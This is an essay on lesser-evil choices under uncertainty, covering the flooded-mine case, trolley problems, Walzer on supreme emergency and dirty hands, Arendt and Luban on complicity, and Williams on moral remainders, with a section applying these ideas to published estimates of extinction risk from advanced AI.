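# Choosing between bad and worse when catastrophe is possible

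## What a choice between bad and worse is

A choice between bad and worse is a decision in which every option brings a serious loss or a serious risk of one. The lesser evil is the option that does or allows the least harm. Doctors, soldiers, rescuers and governments all face such choices, which become harder when one possible result is a catastrophe, a loss so large that the comparison of options depends mostly on it. Human extinction is the extreme case. Philosophers usually begin with a much smaller, invented example whose numbers anyone can check by hand, and the best known of these is about a flooded mine.

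### The miners

Donald Regan described a choice like this in 1980, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit made it a case about miners in *What We Together Do* (1988). Most writers now use Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane's 2010 version, which Andrić quotes in *The Case of the Miners* (2013). Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers do not know which shaft the men are in, and on the evidence each is equally likely. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft where the men are, all ten live. If they block the empty one, all the water runs into the other and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and the man lowest down drowns.

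| Option | Deaths if the men are in A | Deaths if the men are in B | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. For blocking shaft A the sum is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, and for blocking neither it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The rescuers should block neither. That conclusion is easy to accept but also rather strange, because it commits them to one certain death when they had an even chance of losing nobody. They also know before they act that some other act would turn out better. In Parfit's original version, closing a third floodgate saves nine of the ten whatever happens, and he wrote that the right act is "certain to be objectively wrong".

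The rescuers have three options. An outcome is what happens when they take one of them and the men are in a particular shaft. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a reason not to count saving all ten as a fourth option. The rescuers can save all ten in one sense, since one of the acts open to them would do it. But they don't know which act that is, and Schwarz argues that a person's options depend on what they can knowingly do. This matters in other cases because people often condemn a lesser evil by comparing it with a rescue that nobody at the time knew how to perform.

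A choice involves risk when an option has several possible outcomes and the evidence supports probabilities for them. The option's expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Parfit's example, an act has a ½ chance of saving twenty people and a ⅕ chance of killing five, so its expected value is 20/2 − 5/5, or nine lives saved. An expected value may not match any possible outcome. Blocking shaft A has an expected toll of five deaths, but it will kill either ten men or none.

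The best choice depends on p, the probability that the men are in shaft A. Blocking A leads to 10(1 − p) expected deaths, blocking B to 10p, and blocking neither to 1, so leaving both shafts open is best whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Two rescuers could therefore disagree about whether p was 0.3 or 0.7 and still agree to block neither shaft. A rescuer with good grounds for putting p at 0.95 would minimise expected deaths by blocking shaft A, which results in half an expected death and a one-in-twenty chance of drowning all the men. Some people will be uneasy about taking that chance, which is one reason why there are alternatives to expected value.

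### Best in fact and best on the evidence

Parfit called an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe. On his account, unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act. Someone making a decision should aim at subjective rightness, which can differ from doing whatever is most likely to be objectively right. In the mine case, blocking neither shaft is subjectively right even though it has no chance of being the best act in fact, while blocking shaft A has one chance in two.

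Frank Jackson published a medical counterpart to the mine case in 1991. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) sets it out in full. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Every outcome in the mine case was a number of deaths, whereas here different kinds of outcome have to be weighed against each other. Suppose for illustration that a full cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −10,000. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10,000 = −4,995, and drug A has one near 8. Less extreme figures would give the same ranking. Jackson concludes that Jill ought to prescribe drug A, even though she knows that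 one of the other drugs would be better.

Mason uses "objectivism" for the view that rightness depends on actual results, and "prospectivism" for the view that it depends on what is best given the agent's unavoidable ignorance. Fred Feldman, an objectivist, discusses a case with the same structure and insists that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best. Mason is a prospectivist, but she grants that the example alone does not refute him, because it appeals to an intuition he does not share. She also finds Jackson's further argument weak. Jackson argued that a guide to action must in some way be present to the agent's mind, but "do what a reasonable person would do on your evidence" may be no use to somebody who reasons badly. Mason argues instead that morality requires people, where possible, to build uncertainty into their ranking of options. She allows that if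 Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug cures, Jill may naturally say that B would have been the right one, because she wants to do better next time.

Andrić's argument from hindsight is harder for the objectivist to dismiss. He compares the rescuers with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Once Oedipus learns the facts, he judges that he acted wrongly. Suppose the rescuers block shaft A on a guess and find all ten men alive inside it. They will be glad, but they and any bystander can still hold that they took an irresponsible risk with ten lives. If they instead block neither shaft and later learn that the men were in A, they have no reason to withdraw the judgement that they chose correctly. Full information therefore doesn't change the verdict on the rescuers as it does the verdict on Oedipus. Andrić admits that this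 comparison has limits. Oedipus looks like a case in which facts beyond the agent's evidence do decide what was right, and Andrić does not try to explain why the two cases differ.

The mine case also raises a logical puzzle. It seems that if the men are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the men are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. The men are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block one or the other, which contradicts the conclusion that they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane responded by giving up modus ponens for ordinary conditional sentences. Modus ponens is the rule that allows one to infer Q from "if P then Q" together with P. Andrić offers a less drastic solution, arguing that the two conditionals are true only as claims about what it would be best to have happen. They therefore imply nothing about what the rescuers ought to do, just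 as saying that an earthquake ought not to have happened doesn't imply that anyone had a duty.

All of this assumes that the evidence yields probabilities. Mason discusses a case by Holly Smith in which the person deciding has none. Harry, a doctor, knows that each of three treatments might cure his patient. He also knows that, at worst, the patient could lose the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second, or the right hand with the third, in rising order of badness. He has no probabilities for these outcomes, so he cannot calculate expected values. He could apply maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and choose the treatment that endangers the foot. But a colleague who knows the probabilities tells him that this treatment is not the best on the evidence. Harry's trouble is partly that he lacks information his colleague has. Under deep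 uncertainty, by contrast, no one can give well-founded probabilities for the outcomes.

### Choosing an option and living with the choice

Suppose the rescuers leave both shafts open and the lowest man drowns, as they knew he would. They chose rightly, but that does not settle how they should regard his death, or in what frame of mind they could carry out the plan knowing he would die. The table cannot settle this either, because two rescuers may agree on every figure in it while one grieves and the other is indifferent. Rescuers who grieve equally may also disagree about the sandbags.

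Any choice of this kind raises the questions of which option is right and what attitude a person may take towards a certain or probable loss. The two affect each other in practice. A rescuer who cannot bear to accept one death may risk ten. One who accepts that death too early may stop looking for signs of where the men are, when a single good clue could have saved everyone.

### Why advanced AI raises both questions

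Several people who build or study advanced AI believe it could kill everyone. Their options all look bad, because continuing runs that risk, stopping gives up whatever good the technology would do, and a company that stops alone may leave the work to its rivals. People disagree about the probabilities.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, in a public reply to a colleague who had just resigned (Los Angeles Times, *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?*, 2026). The same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found the field, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). In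 *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (3 October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a chance of about 50 per cent that "we all die" because of AI systems smarter than humans. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome and that development should pause now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is close to certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone if someone built it with present methods, though he still thinks people can choose not to build it. He offers no percentage, as International Business Times Australia notes, but he and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99 per cent,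 along with the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, that such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Other estimates are much lower. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports two studies from 2023. In one, 89 people with strong forecasting records, together with other experts, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent. In the other, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10 to 25 per cent for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. These estimates are only partly comparable because they cover different outcomes and periods, but Irving's figure is still more than a hundred times the lowest.

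Hinton himself has said that anybody who estimates these probabilities is making a wild guess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the people who issue them have no special knowledge to draw on. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues similarly in a passage quoted by The Irish Times that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless", and so they reveal little about the world. Wide disagreement alone does not establish this, because one party could have better evidence than the rest. Véliz herself judges the low forecasts to be probably closer to the truth, which she could hardly do if nobody had any clue. Still, the objection is partly right. In the mine, the evidence supports a probability of one half. Irving disclaims precision and says that his one half is meant to highlight how many fundamental debates remain unresolved, but unresolved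 debates do not by themselves make two outcomes equally likely.

The choice has to be made without waiting for better numbers. Irving expects the disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, and carrying on as before is also an option, with its own outcomes. But the objection does change the kind of reasoning available. The rescuers could disagree about p and still agree on what to do, because one option was best across most of the range. It is much harder to tell whether any option in AI policy is best across a range from 0.38 per cent to near certainty, and the answer depends on each option's drawbacks and how far it would lower the risk.

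In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, a post of 16 October, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) offers a calculation that seems to avoid the dispute. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The world population is just over eight billion, so a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would save that many lives in expectation whether the risk began at 10 per cent or at 50. But an estimate of how much mathematicians could reduce the risk is no easier to justify than an estimate of the risk itself.

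Gowers does not know how worried he should be about AI, and he writes that part of him resisted thinking about it for fear of moral responsibilities he would rather not face. He asks whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within five years and did not make a big effort to reduce it.

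## When harm may be done to prevent greater harm

The rescuers in the flooded mine let one man drown, but they do not kill him. Some choices are harder because the only way to prevent a large harm is to inflict a smaller one on somebody who has done nothing to bring it on. A lesser-evil justification is the claim that inflicting the smaller harm is justified even though it infringes that person's rights. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) argue in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* that the harm prevented must be great enough relative to the stringency of the right infringed.

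Harming someone to prevent a greater harm is justified only if the harm prevented is much greater than the harm done and there is no less harmful way to prevent it. Someone who could clear a railway line by shouting a warning may not divert the train into a bystander, however many people the diversion would save. Self-defence is different because an attacker normally loses the right not to be harmed by the defence. A bystander harmed to prevent a greater harm has lost no such right, which is why it may be appropriate to feel guilty even when the harm was justified.

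### Trolley and Transplant

In Trolley, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A pedestrian could flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it would kill a workman who cannot get out of the way. In Transplant, five patients will die without new organs, and a surgeon could save them by killing a healthy young man and giving them his organs.

Each act kills one person and saves five. Yet most nonconsequentialists, who think that results are not all that matters, hold that Pedestrian may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. Kamm (2024) treats the pair as a challenge to anyone who believes in a side constraint on harming, a limit on harming people who pose no threat that holds even when harming them would do more good. They have to explain why the constraint rules out operating but not turning the trolley. She notes that the same problem arises when an official could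 redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city to a small country town, and when the harm is serious injury rather than death.

One common explanation distinguishes killing someone as a side effect from killing them as a means. If the sidetrack were empty, turning the trolley would still save the five, so Workman's death is a side effect. The surgeon's plan fails without the young man's body, so he would die as a means to saving the others. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer add a case called Push, in which Pedestrian can stop the trolley only by shoving Workman in front of it. They hold that people have a more stringent right against being killed as a means than against being killed as a side effect, so saving five lives is enough to justify turning the trolley but not pushing Workman. On this view, the numbers still count, but whether a number is large enough depends on what will happen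 to whom, and how.

Someone who judges acts only by their results can also condemn the surgeon, for instance because people would stop going to hospitals if surgeons did this. But that makes the young man's protection depend on whether anyone finds out, and the risk of discovery seems the wrong reason for not killing him.

### Whether anyone must do the lesser evil

Suppose that Pedestrian may turn the trolley. Most nonconsequentialists think she may also leave it alone. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that she ordinarily has to turn it. Frowe treats such cases as rescues, and holds that people have a duty to rescue unless doing so costs them too much or violates someone else's rights. As Gordon-Solmon and Pummer set it out, her argument has three premises:

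1. *Preventing Harm*: a person must minimise harm to others when she can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. By turning the trolley, Pedestrian would minimise harm to others without violating anyone's rights.
3. Pedestrian can turn the trolley without bearing an unreasonable cost.

It follows that she must turn it. The argument depends on the meaning of "violating". To violate a right here is to contravene it impermissibly. Turning the trolley contravenes Workman's right not to be killed, but doesn't violate it if there is a good lesser-evil justification. Anyone who already agrees that Pedestrian may turn the trolley will therefore find the second premise difficult to deny. Preventing Harm also fits how people judge ordinary rescues, since few would say that a passer-by may leave a child to drown to keep his shoes dry.

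Critics have attacked all three premises. Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the second in 2008, arguing that turning the trolley would violate Workman's rights. Alec Walen and David Wasserman reject the third, arguing that turning the trolley makes Pedestrian a killer and that nobody should be forced to become one. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer agree with Frowe on the second and third premises but reject the first, Preventing Harm.

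Their argument starts from Frowe's concession that the moral reasons for and against an act may be exactly balanced, in which case a person may do either. But then Preventing Harm is false as it stands, because Pedestrian could sometimes minimise harm without violating rights or bearing an unreasonable cost and still be free not to. Frowe needs a weaker principle that applies only when the moral reasons to minimise harm outweigh the reasons to refrain. She can accept this and still say that exceptions are very rare. If saving five lives exactly balanced Workman's right, then saving five lives and a sixth person's leg would outweigh it, and turning the trolley would be a duty.

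Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that the reasons may be only roughly balanced. Someone choosing between two otherwise identical law firms should take the one that pays slightly more, but someone torn between law and philosophy may remain torn even after the law firm raises its offer a little, because the two careers are good in such different ways. They suggest that killing one person and letting five die differ in a similar way, so a sixth life would strengthen the case for turning the trolley without settling it.

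They also offer a simple model in which saving at least N lives makes it permissible to contravene a right, and saving more than M × N lives makes it a duty, where M is greater than 1. N is larger for more stringent rights. For illustration, they set M at 5, and N at 3 in Trolley and 100 in Push, which gives the following ranges.

| Act | Pedestrian may not do it | She may, but need not | She must |
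|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley | to save 1 or 2 | to save 3 to 15 | to save more than 15 |
| Pushing Workman | to save fewer than 100 | to save 100 to 500 | to save more than 500 |

The particular figures are not important to the model, which is meant to show that a more stringent right leaves a wider range in which people may choose for themselves. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that rough balance is at least as plausible as Frowe's assumption that the reasons are either exactly balanced or unequal. They find no argument for that assumption in her paper. This is enough to block her proof, but it does not establish that Pedestrian is free to refuse. *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (Gordon-Solmon 2023) defends this freedom at greater length.

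Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, also rejects Preventing Harm and defends the usual verdict that Pedestrian may turn the trolley but need not. He adds an independent argument, originally Kamm's, that she may choose not to turn it.

The dispute is over whether a person may decline to do the lesser evil. On Frowe's view, a Pedestrian who cannot bring herself to kill Workman does wrong by standing by, unless acting would require too great a sacrifice from her. She does nothing wrong on her critics' view, and neither does an official who refuses to flood a village to save a slightly larger one. But refusing is no longer permissible when enough lives are at stake. In the model above, Pedestrian must turn the trolley once it threatens sixteen people, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think that a hundred would surely be enough. They and Frowe would therefore agree about most catastrophes.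 Someone who wants to refuse even then has to argue that no number of lives can override the right in question, or that acting would require too great a sacrifice from her.

### Where a threshold could lie

The model is a form of threshold deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that rights hold only until the stakes pass some level. An absolutist would forbid the surgeon to kill one person even to save a million, while someone who counted only lives would let him kill one to save two. Threshold deontologists reject both verdicts, so they have to set the level somewhere between two lives and a million.

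The usual objection is that any such threshold is arbitrary. Suppose the threshold in Push is 100 lives. Shoving Workman in front of the trolley to save 99 people is then gravely wrong, but if one more person wanders onto the track, the same shove becomes permissible, although that person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. The 99 would even have reason to hope that someone else joins them on the track, since nothing else could save them.

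One reply is that the threshold is vague. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, yet some men are plainly bald. If the threshold is vague in the same way, no single additional person makes all the difference. Rough balance weakens the objection further, because crossing the lower threshold gives Pedestrian only a permission, and the duty arises at a much higher number. But neither reply explains why the vague region should lie near 100 rather than 10,000, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer do not derive their figures from anything.

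So the objection is strong against anyone who claims to know where the level is. It is much weaker against the claim that a level exists, because the alternatives are to let a city die rather than kill one person, or to let the surgeon operate. In practice, the worry is that people who want to do harm will set the level wherever it suits them. This is especially tempting in war, when governments regularly describe their situation as desperate.

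### Supreme emergency

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, looks for a threshold that does not depend on a number. He thinks the rule against deliberately attacking civilians holds in ordinary war even for an army that is about to lose. He allows exceptions only in what he calls a supreme emergency, a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Losing territory or paying heavy indemnities does not qualify. Even in a supreme emergency, he thinks attacks on the innocent are justified only if there is no other way to fight and win.

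Walzer doubts that the justification is simply that a nation may kill a smaller number of people to save a larger number, because large nations would then have more licence than small ones. He thinks a world in which individuals are sometimes murdered is bearable, but one in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is not. He admits some hesitation, because individuals may not kill innocent people to save their own lives, and he is not sure he can explain why a political community may. The best explanation he offers is that leaders can choose to sacrifice themselves for a moral rule but cannot choose to sacrifice their countrymen.

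His main example is the British bombing of German cities. In June 1940 British aircrews had orders to identify and aim at particular targets and not to bomb indiscriminately. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, they were instructed simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 they were to aim at built-up areas, and expressly not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that year that bombing working-class housing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

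Walzer thinks that Britain passed both tests between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942. He thinks a Nazi victory would have been an evil beyond calculation, and it looked close, since France had fallen and Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon against Germany, and they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. According to a 1941 study, about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all the planes sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point.

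He describes the decision as a wager in which a leader commits a definite crime in the hope of averting an immeasurable evil. He puts no probabilities on it and says he has no clear idea how anyone could calculate them. But he thinks the bombing was easier to justify the more certain a German victory seemed without it. A leader who makes the wager must first have studied the case, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives. Even a leader who wins the wager may never learn whether the crime was necessary.

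Necessity is the weakest part of Walzer's case. Churchill said in September 1940 that only the bombers provided "the means of victory", but Walzer himself comments that nobody had a right to be so certain. Some British commanders wanted to use the planes to support ground troops instead, and Britain could have postponed its offensive until it had better means. Walzer's defence therefore depends on how likely Germany was to win if Britain waited, which he leaves open. Whether a small chance of success can justify so great a harm is a further question.

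The verdict on the later bombing is much clearer. In July 1942 Churchill observed that Britain had relied on bombing when it was fighting alone, but that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had since opened other possibilities. Nazism was as evil as before, but its victory was no longer imminent and there were other ways to prevent it. The raids still continued and grew until the destruction of Dresden in 1945, when the war was virtually won. They killed some 300,000 Germans in all, most of them civilians, and the great majority of those civilians died after the emergency had passed. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, now argued that the raids would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer replies that even if this were true, it would not justify deliberately killing civilians, because the rule already forbids leaders to do so for benefits such as a shorter war.

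He finds a different fault in the case for dropping the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. American leaders compared the bombing with an invasion of Japan, which their military advisers thought might cause as many as a million more American casualties and many more Japanese ones. But the invasion was the Americans' own plan, and they needed it only because they insisted on unconditional surrender. They could have tried to negotiate, and a harm is not the lesser evil merely because it is better than whatever else one had planned to do.

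*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the possibility that an enemy could invoke the same exception. Walzer's tests apply to any political community, and by 1945 German leaders could have claimed that theirs faced destruction. The best answer is that an aggressor can usually end the danger another way, by ending the war. But that answer relies on the aggressor seeing itself as one, and governments seldom do. Walzer thinks even Churchill was exaggerating when he spoke of a supreme emergency in 1939, while arguing for mining neutral Norway's waters.

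### Arendt's objection

The bombing began as a desperate measure and continued for almost three years after the reason for it had gone. In Walzer's account, it also became the precedent for the firebombing of Tokyo and then for the use of the atomic bomb. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that lesser evils tend to develop in this way. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* dates her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (republished 2023) to 1964, when she was defending the idea of individual responsibility after her reports on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In the essay, Arendt considers the German officials who claimed to have stayed in their posts under Hitler to prevent something worse. She replies that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil."

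She adds that totalitarian governments deliberately use lesser evils to accustom people to evil as such. For example, an official might agree to compile a register of a minority because the police would otherwise do it violently. He then uses the register to dismiss members of the minority from their jobs because the alternative is to expel them from the country, and later organises their expulsion because the alternative is to kill them. Each time he may be right that refusing would lead to something worse, but he compares each step only with the next threat, never with the situation at the start. His register makes the dismissals and the expulsion easier, and when the killing starts, the killers use it to find their victims.

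Arendt's own example is the persecution of the Jews in Germany. A law of 1933 removed them from the civil service, the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away their citizenship, and deportation and mass murder followed. At each stage, she writes, people accepted the new measure, arguing that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She makes two separate claims here. One is that people who do lesser evils lose their moral judgement. The other is that a series of lesser evils can lead to the greatest, which could happen even to an official who always knew he was doing wrong.

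She advised people to withdraw from public life. The regime could not have survived without its civil servants' expertise, and she did not think their private disapproval counted for anything. She conceded that staying might have made political sense if insiders had at least tried to overthrow Hitler early on.

The best reply is Luban's *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), which tests Arendt's claims against the careers of two lawyers in the Third Reich. Helmuth James von Moltke worked for military intelligence, where he fought against criminal orders, once alone against twenty-five others. He never joined the Nazi Party, and he became a martyr of the resistance. Bernhard Lösener was a Nazi by conviction and the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. He helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws, but fought for clauses that reduced the number of people they would harm. Luban credits him with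 saving many people, perhaps thousands, and finds that neither man's judgement decayed as Arendt predicted.

Luban concludes that Arendt is wrong to think that people who stay must either collapse morally or contribute to the collapse of others. Two cases are enough to refute a claim that strong, but they are weak evidence of how often staying works. Luban grants that neither man was typical, and much of the evidence about Lösener comes from his own memoir and testimony. Lösener's good deeds also do not cancel his harmful ones. He still wrote parts of a law that persecuted people, even if his replacement would have written a worse one.

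Moltke's record is much cleaner, but staying had a drawback even in his case. Friedrich Reck, a conservative diarist who hated the Nazis and died in Dachau, denounced Moltke as one of the men who had given the regime cover. Reck almost certainly knew nothing about Moltke's legal work. If someone that hostile to the Nazis could mistake Moltke for a supporter, seeing a man with his famous name in government service could have reassured other Germans.

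Luban accepts enough of Arendt's argument to attach conditions to staying. An official must keep trying to achieve some good or prevent some particular harm, and Luban suspects that this constant effort also kept the two men's judgement intact. Otherwise officials risk falling into what James Thomson, who resigned from the American government over the Vietnam War, called the "effectiveness trap", in which they stay silent to preserve their influence for a more important fight, and may go on doing so for ever. An official also needs allies, or at least silent sympathisers, to have any room to resist. Without them he is taking part in an evil that he cannot reduce, and Luban agrees with Arendt that he should leave.

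## What remains owed after choosing the lesser evil

An official who stays in his post and softens a cruel law may have chosen rightly, but the people the law still harms may have a complaint against him. A moral remainder is whatever he owes them or ought to feel about his part in the harm, such as regret, an apology or an attempt at repair. Philosophers disagree about whether a remainder means that he did wrong, though few deny that such responses can be appropriate after a justified harm.

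### Duties that lose

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic argument for remainders in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. He compares conflicts of duty with conflicts of belief and of desire. A person who holds two beliefs that cannot both be true, and finds out which is false, stops holding it. But someone who wants both to live by the sea and to keep a job inland can choose the job and still miss the sea. Williams thinks duties are more like desires in this respect. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon ought to save his daughter and ought to lead the Greek army to Troy, but the fleet can sail only if he sacrifices her. Even if he is right to sail, he still had a duty to her and failed in it, and Williams thinks he has reason to regret that.

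This way of describing Agamemnon leads to a logical difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out:

1. Agamemnon ought to save his daughter.
2. He ought to lead the army to Troy.
3. He cannot do both.
4. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
5. If he ought to do both, he can do both.

The first, second, fourth and fifth statements together imply that he can do both, which contradicts the third. Williams rejects the fourth, known as the agglomeration principle. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's account of moral conflict but thinks rejecting the principle outright is too crude. Someone who ought to feed the dog and ought to lock the door surely ought to do both, so Beirlaen makes the principle conditional on "ought" implying "can".

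A contradiction also follows without agglomeration. For Agamemnon, leading the army rules out saving his daughter. If a duty to do something carries with it a duty to do whatever that involves, he has a duty not to save her, so saving her is both required and forbidden. The Encyclopedia calls this argument harder to resist. But both arguments are about what a person ought to do all things considered. Someone who thinks Agamemnon should sail can say without contradiction that his duty to his daughter was real but outweighed.

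Fives (2024) raises a different objection: Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. People act against defeated reasons all the time, often without cause for regret. Someone who skips a good film to see a better one, for example, had a reason to see the first but need not regret missing it. Agamemnon's case most likely differs because he owed his duty to a person. His daughter had a claim on him, and the importance of the war does not compensate her for losing what she was owed.

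### Jim and the lorry driver

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams describes a traveller called Jim who arrives in a small South American town. Twenty Indians stand tied against a wall. The captain has picked them at random and is about to have them killed to discourage protests against the government. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one himself. If he does, the other nineteen go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. The captives beg him to accept.

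Jim's choice is in one way easier than turning a trolley towards a bystander, because the man he shoots would die in any case. Even so, Jim will have killed a man, and he would seem to have missed something if he walked away thinking only of the nineteen he saved. Since his choice causes no extra death, something else must be troubling him.

Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. He used this case, and another about George, a chemist offered weapons work, to criticise utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. According to *Utilitarianism and Obviousness* (2004), his complaint is that utilitarians have to say it is obvious that Jim should shoot, when it isn't. The article replies that utilitarianism is not obviously true either, so a utilitarian can easily explain why people hesitate. This reply addresses doubts about the decision,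 but not what Jim should feel after making it.

In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Williams argues that if shooting is the best act, a strict utilitarian must regard Jim's horror at it as irrational and give it no weight. He argues that a person who came to see his moral feelings this way, as unpleasant events that merely happen to him, would lose his integrity in the most literal sense. Williams also objects to the idea that Jim would be responsible for twenty deaths if he refused. Pedro would do the killing, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

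In a later essay, "Moral Luck", Williams used the term "agent-regret" for a kind of regret "which a person can feel only towards his past actions" (quoted in *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past*, 2024). His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child. In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) adds that the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child suddenly darts out in front of him. Any witness may regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed her. Williams thought other people would rightly try to console the driver, but he would have had doubts about a driver who accepted the consolation too readily.

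The driver has done nothing wrong. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* therefore holds that his action calls for agent-regret rather than guilt, which belongs to faulty or wrongful behaviour. This weakens any argument that Jim's feelings show he acted wrongly, because a blameless person can have very similar feelings. But the driver desperately wishes he had taken another road, whereas Jim would have to say that he would shoot again in the same position.

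### The leader who orders torture

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) makes a stronger claim than Williams, that a leader may do the right thing and be guilty of a moral crime for doing it. He imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. The politician goes to the colony's capital to negotiate and finds it in the middle of a terrorist campaign. Bombs hidden in apartment buildings will go off within twenty-four hours, and a captured rebel leader knows, or probably knows, where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, and said so often and angrily during his election campaign, but he orders the man tortured for the sake of the people in the buildings.

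Suppose the order to torture meets every condition for a justified harm. Walzer still thinks it isn't enough for the politician to feel very bad. St Augustine described a soldier who is saddened by killing in a just war but does not think it wrong. The politician does think torture wrong, so he should believe himself guilty, and Walzer thinks that belief would be true. Walzer calls this having dirty hands, a phrase he takes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. He writes of the moral politician that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him," because a man who was only moral would have refused to give the order, and one who was only a politician would pretend that his hands were clean.

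Some utilitarians reply that moral rules are guidelines that summarise past calculations, so a leader with good reason to depart from one has nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer answers that people who break moral rules offer excuses as well as justifications, and an excuse admits a fault while a justification denies it. Hamlet does both when he tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind". He admits that he is being cruel, but he expects kindness to come of it.

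Another utilitarian, R. M. Hare, thought guilt was useful because people who would feel guilty about breaking a rule will be slow to break it. Walzer points out that a leader who accepted this explanation would have no reason to believe he was guilty, so the useful feeling would probably fade. He compares two members of a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, though nobody knows which. One man thinks the execution is just, so it is good if the blanks spare him some pain. The other believes the victim is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him too, he cannot have taken that belief very seriously.

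The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty explained a leader's anguish differently, as uncertainty about whether the terrible thing he is doing will work. On that view, finding the bombs would clear him. Walzer accepts that the leader would be relieved but sees no reason for him to think himself justified, and considers a gambler's anxiety "of no great moral interest". The mine case partly supports Walzer, because a lucky guess about the shafts would still have been reckless.

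### The charge of contradiction

Calling the order both right and wrong sounds contradictory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, those who believe in dirty hands cannot reply that it was right in some respects and wrong in others, because both verdicts are about the whole act. The philosopher Kai Nielsen called the idea of dirty hands "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". He thinks a leader choosing between two evils should always choose the lesser, and that a leader who does so has simply done right. The leader will feel guilty, as decent people do when they act against a deep moral constraint, but that does not make him guilty.

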